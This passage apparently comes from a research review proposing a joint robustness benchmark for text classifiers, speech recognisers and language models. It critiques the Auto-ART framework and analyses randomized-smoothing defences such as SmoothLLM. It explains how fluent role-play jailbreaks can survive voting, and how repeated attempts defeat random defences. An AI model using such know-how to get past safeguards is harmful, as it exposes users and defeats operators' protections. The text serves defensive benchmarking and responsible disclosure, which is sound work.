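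A joint benchmark could copy the standard attacks, the independent testing and the separate column for the lowest known score. The limits on admissible defences would be harder to copy. Text is discrete, so a rule about gradients with respect to the input doesn't carry over directly, and a ban on randomness would exclude many language-model defences. A better rule would admit these defences but leave them unranked until someone has tested them adaptively.

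However, adaptive tests alone would not sustain a leaderboard. RobustML, an earlier project, relied entirely on outsiders to test published defences, and *RobustBench* reports that they did so too rarely to keep it up to date.

### What Auto-ART has and has not validated

*AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) presents an open-source framework with much wider coverage. It has more than 50 attacks and 28 defence modules for images, text, audio, language models and agents (models that use tools), but only two of the attacks are for audio. The total number of attacks is unclear. A diagram gives 53, but the counts for five of the categories alone add up to at least 60, possibly because some attacks belong to more than one category.

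Auto-ART's experiments cover far less than the framework does. Talluri tested ten image classifiers from RobustBench, all trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. Six attacks are listed in the set-up, and none of the experiments measures how well the 28 defence modules work. Auto-ART also passes 346 automated software tests, which show that the code runs but don't measure the strength of its attacks. The success rate of less than 5 per cent given for attacks on agents is a pass mark built into the framework, not a measured result.

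The most useful result is that the ten models were less robust when tested against more kinds of image change. They had been ranked by their resistance to changes that are limited in how much they can alter any one pixel. When Talluri also tested changes measured in other ways, robust accuracy was 12.3 points lower on average and 23.5 points lower for the worst kind of change. The abstract describes 23.5 points as the gap between average and worst-case robustness, but that gap is 11.2 points.

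Auto-ART also screens models for gradient masking before it attacks them. Talluri reports that it detects 92 per cent of cases (11 of 12 configurations), but Talluri chose the warning threshold to reach this rate on the same 12. The main signal is a gradient that is too large on average. A model whose gradients are all zero would not trigger this signal, although zero gradients are one of the clearest forms of masking. The full detector requires two of three signals, and such a model could trigger only the comparison of white-box and black-box attacks, so the detector would miss it.

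A second screening measure estimates robustness from how far apart the classes lie inside the model. Talluri reports that its ranking of models agrees with AutoAttack's, with a Kendall's tau of 0.82, where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation. But three of the ten reference accuracies don't match the RobustBench entries for the named models. A single calculation from the published figures gives a tau of 0.87, which falls to 0.56 when the RobustBench accuracies are used for those three models. If Talluri tested the models named in the table, the measure is a much poorer substitute for an attack than the paper claims.

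Auto-ART could still supply code for a joint benchmark. Its text and audio attacks would first need the checks that its image attacks received, and the screening step would need testing on models not used to set its thresholds.

### A joint design, step by step

A joint benchmark would start with paired items, each with a written and a spoken version. For example, a text classifier would assign the command "turn the heating off in the kitchen" to a category such as "heating off", a speech recogniser would transcribe a recording of it, and a language model that controls the heating would receive it as text or audio. The benchmark should match harmful requests with harmless ones on similar subjects, so that it also measures unnecessary refusals. Several people should record each item, and listeners should confirm the words in the recordings before any attack begins.

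Pairing makes differences between text and speech easier to detect. Suppose that an attack breaks $b$ items only in speech and $c$ only in text, out of $n$ pairs. The difference in attack success rate and its standard error are

$$d = \frac{b-c}{n}, \qquad \text{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}.$$

In an invented example, 400 requests are each tested in speech and in text. Of these, 60 get past the model's safeguards in both forms, 40 only in speech and 20 only in text. The success rates are therefore 25 per cent for speech and 20 per cent for text, and the standard error of the difference is 1.9 points. With the same rates but a separate set of 400 requests for each form, the standard error would be 2.9 points, too large for a five-point difference to be statistically significant. The spoken items should also come with a comprehension check, like the one in Omni-SafetyBench,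 so that misheard requests aren't counted as safe responses.

The fixed track runs the same attacks on every release of a system. It can store the adversarial prompts for language models, but it has to store the attack code and settings for speech recognisers, because Xie and colleagues found that recordings built against one recogniser barely affected another. The track is meant to catch old weaknesses that return, so a good result should not count as evidence that the system resists new attacks.

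For the adaptive track, the maintainers declare a budget in advance. For example, they might allow 1,000 queries per item, 100 hours on one graphics processor and two weeks of a researcher's time, with full access to the defence's code. The tester first tries all the attacks in the fixed track and keeps their successes. This would have prevented the odd result in He and colleagues' study, where simple attacks beat adaptive ones. The tester then adapts the attack and checks it on a deliberately weakened version of the defence. The report should include the whole curve of successes against effort. If the curve is still rising at the end, the final figure applies to that budget and is little guide to results under a larger one.

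Both tracks need private test items, to expose defences tuned to the public ones, and private families of attack, to expose defences that work only against familiar attacks. The maintainers should limit how often developers can see their scores on this private material, since each score reveals something about the test. They should also retire items after a set period and publish them so that outsiders can check for errors.

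People should validate each judge on the answers it will score, by labelling a random sample from each combination of input form, attack type and defence, including answers that the judge rated safe. The sample must be fairly large when attacks rarely succeed. If a judge wrongly flags none of $n$ harmless answers, the 95 per cent upper limit on its false-positive rate is about $3/n$, so it takes about 300 such answers to show that the rate is below 1 per cent. For recognisers, people would instead check whether the score reflects a real loss of meaning.

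The result is a profile for each system. For a language model, it would contain performance on ordinary tasks, the benign refusal rate, the share of items broken by at least one fixed attack, the adaptive curve, the delay and the judge's error rates. *Never compromise with vulnerabilities* (Jiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) likewise recommends reporting clean and adversarial performance together, with attack success rate and calibration. A speech recogniser's profile would replace the benign refusal rate with WER on clean speech and show the results at each loudness level.

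### The argument over a single score

A profile is harder to use than a ranking. A buyer has to choose one product, and developers are more likely to enter a contest that somebody can win. A scoring rule fixed in advance also prevents developers from picking the measure that makes their product look best. In the *TeleAI-Safety* experiment, a researcher could have made either of two attacks look better by choosing the judge, and an agreed rule would have removed that choice.

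But someone has to set the weights, and they can hide important differences. Auto-ART's Security Score is

$$S = 0.4\,\text{Acc} + 0.4\,(1-\overline{\text{attack success rate}}) + 0.2\,\text{CertRob},$$

where Acc is accuracy, the bar denotes an average over attacks, and CertRob is the share of items with a mathematical guarantee of robustness. Consider two invented classifiers, neither with any guarantee, under a single attack. One has 95 per cent clean accuracy and an attack success rate of 60 per cent, and the other has 75 and 40 per cent. Both score 0.54, although the first is right on 38 per cent of items under attack and the second on 45.

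The formula is even less suitable for comparing different kinds of model. A recogniser or language model without a usable guarantee could never score above 0.8. Averaging over attacks also rewards a defence that blocks many weak attacks but misses the strongest. Carlini criticised DEEPSEC, an earlier image benchmark, for averaging over attacks instead of reporting the worst case.

A single ranking is reasonable when the task and the attacker's goal and budget are the same. RobustBench has a separate leaderboard for each dataset and type of image change, ranks models by the lowest robust accuracy anyone has found for each, and lists clean accuracy beside it. A joint benchmark could do the same within each task. It should not rank a speech recogniser against a text classifier, because no user has to choose between them.

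### A blueprint for random changes and a vote

A defence blueprint should contain enough detail for another developer to rebuild the defence and know when it is likely to fail. It should have fields for where the defence acts, how it works, what it assumes about the attack, what other components it needs, how its developers tuned it and on which data, its overhead, and its known weaknesses. It should also list every attack tried on the defence, with the budget and result of each, and give a version number that identifies the exact defence tested.

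One defence has versions for all three kinds of model. It makes several randomly altered copies of the input, runs the model on each, and combines the results. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) divides this process into perturbation, aggregation and response.

*Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models* (2025) names two versions of smoothing for text classifiers, RSMI and SelfDenoise. The recogniser column below comes from *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition*, by Olivier and Raj, with DeepSpeech 2 as the recogniser. The version for language models comes from *SmoothLLM* (2023). Entries marked "illustrative" are invented, and those marked "proposed" are tests a developer should run.

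| Field | Text classifier | Speech recogniser | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where it acts | Text and predicted labels | Waveform and transcripts | Prompt and answers |
| Random change | Hides or alters words | Adds noise | Replaces a share of the characters |
| What the vote counts | Labels | Words at each position | A judge's verdicts on the answers |
| Assumption about the attack | Depends on a few chosen words | Much weaker than the added noise | Fails when enough characters change |
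| Other components | None | Word timings | A judge |
| Settings to tune | Share of words, copies | Noise level, copies, training on noisy speech | Share of characters, copies, voting margin |
| Cost without an attack | 11 runs; accuracy falls from 92 to 90% (illustrative) | 16 runs; WER rises from 9.7 to 12% | 11 answers and 11 verdicts (illustrative) |
| Adaptive test | Search using average confidence over many copies (proposed) | 50 steps of PGD, with gradients averaged over 16 random draws | Search for fluent prompts that survive most changes (proposed) |
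| Likely weakness | Substitutions that fool most copies | Loud perturbations | Fluent jailbreaks |

The arithmetic of the vote is the same for classifiers and language models. If each of 11 copies independently gives a certain outcome with probability $p$, a majority gives that outcome with probability

$$\sum_{j=6}^{11}\binom{11}{j}p^j(1-p)^{11-j}.$$

These are illustrative values.

| Chance for one copy | Chance after the vote |
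|---|---|
| 20% | 1.2% |
| 40% | 24.7% |
| 60% | 75.3% |
| 80% | 98.8% |

A majority vote over altered copies of a text helps a classifier when most copies get the right label and hurts it when most get the wrong one. With a language model, a fragile string of characters that draws a harmful answer on 20 per cent of the copies almost never produces a harmful majority, but a fluent role-play prompt that does so on 80 per cent produces one nearly every time. The vote would then make the role-play attack more reliable than it is against a single altered copy.

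Randomness also gives the attacker new chances. If the defence makes new random changes on every attempt, an attack with a 1.2 per cent chance of success per attempt has a 44 per cent chance of working at least once in 50 independent attempts. A test that fixes the random seed would miss this.

The vote needs redesigning for speech. Olivier and Raj found that 100 noisy copies of a recording typically produced 100 different transcripts, so a vote between whole transcripts has no majority. At the higher of their two noise levels, DeepSpeech 2 had a WER of 63 per cent on unattacked speech with one noisy copy, and 69 per cent with a whole-transcript vote over 100 copies. Voting word by word over 16 copies lowered the WER to 50 per cent. Adding training on noisy speech lowered it further to 12 per cent, so the training contributed much more than the vote.

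The attack on the defence was properly adaptive, since it averaged gradients over the random noise and approximated them through the filter that some versions use to clean the audio. Attacks on the best version needed perturbations ten times larger (20 decibels) than before to produce even part of a chosen sentence. This result supports the blueprint for these recognisers in 2021, but it isn't evidence for the classifier or language-model versions.

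A language model needs yet another kind of vote, because two good answers seldom share the same wording. SmoothLLM has a judge decide whether each answer is a successful jailbreak:

$$V = \mathbf{1}\Big[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\text{JB}\big(\text{LLM}(Q_j)\big) > \gamma\Big],$$

where $Q_j$ is an altered prompt, JB is 1 for a jailbreak and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma$ is the voting margin. The system then returns one of the answers that agrees with $V$. If most of the answers are jailbreaks, the user gets a jailbreak. A developer with an accurate judge could simply block every harmful answer, so the defence has to show an advantage over using the same judge as a filter. The benchmark should also score the result with a different judge, or both may make the same mistakes.

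SmoothLLM's original assumption is also very strong. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025), which proposes a probabilistic certificate for the defence, calls an attack string "k-unstable" if every string that differs from it in at least $k$ characters fails. Taken literally, no other working attack string of the same length can differ from it in that many places. The assumption is more plausible for random changes, which rarely produce another working attack, but it still describes fragile strings, not persuasive requests in ordinary language.

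All three versions of the defence use random copies, need to be tested with attacks on the average result, and run the model many times. The type of noise, the unit of the vote and the guarantee depend on the kind of model. RobustBench would exclude all three versions because they are random, so they belong in the adaptive track.

### Who would pay, and what to release

RobustBench is cheap to host. According to its maintenance plan, storing the 24 gigabytes of saved models cost two US dollars a month. The research groups ran the tests on graphics processors they already had, and each test in their examples took between 1.6 and 15.1 hours. Public research grants in Germany and the US, including military funding, supported the team, along with some private money.

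Labour would be the main cost of a joint benchmark. As an illustration, testing 20 defences a year on the adaptive track, with two weeks of skilled work for each, would take 40 weeks, close to one full-time job. That excludes speakers, listeners, expert labellers and software maintenance. RobustBench's main list has no paper dated later than 2024, and Armory's developers moved on as DARPA's programme neared its end, so a grant that covers only construction would not be enough.

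If developers paid for their own tests, they might choose the most lenient tester. A common fund would reduce this risk if the maintainers assigned the testers. Jiang and colleagues suggest that evidence of robustness could support procurement rules and independent certification, which would also give buyers and regulators a reason to contribute to the fund. A consortium such as MLCommons could run the fixed track. Public money would suit the adaptive track best, because its findings may embarrass the companies that would otherwise fund it.

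Releasing the attacks involves a different trade-off. Talluri argues that attackers can already find the methods in published papers, so withholding tools mainly stops defenders from measuring their exposure. This is a good argument for releasing code for old attacks, but a weaker one for releasing a newly optimised prompt that works on a product in use, because someone with no technical skill can copy it. Talluri also says that Auto-ART limits misuse by reporting results in a format for security teams, but the report format doesn't restrict the attack code, which anyone can download.

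Publishing a jailbreak prompt can be more dangerous than publishing an audio perturbation, because many jailbreak prompts work on several models, whereas a perturbation computed for one recogniser may have little effect on another. A benchmark could publish its interfaces, scoring code and older attacks, but give new prompts first to the affected developers and approved outside reviewers. It could release those prompts more widely after a fixed delay, or earlier if the developers have dealt with the weakness. The reviewers need the attack code as well as the results, because errors like those *AdversariaLLM* uncovered can make a defence look strong for years if nobody outside the project can inspect the test.
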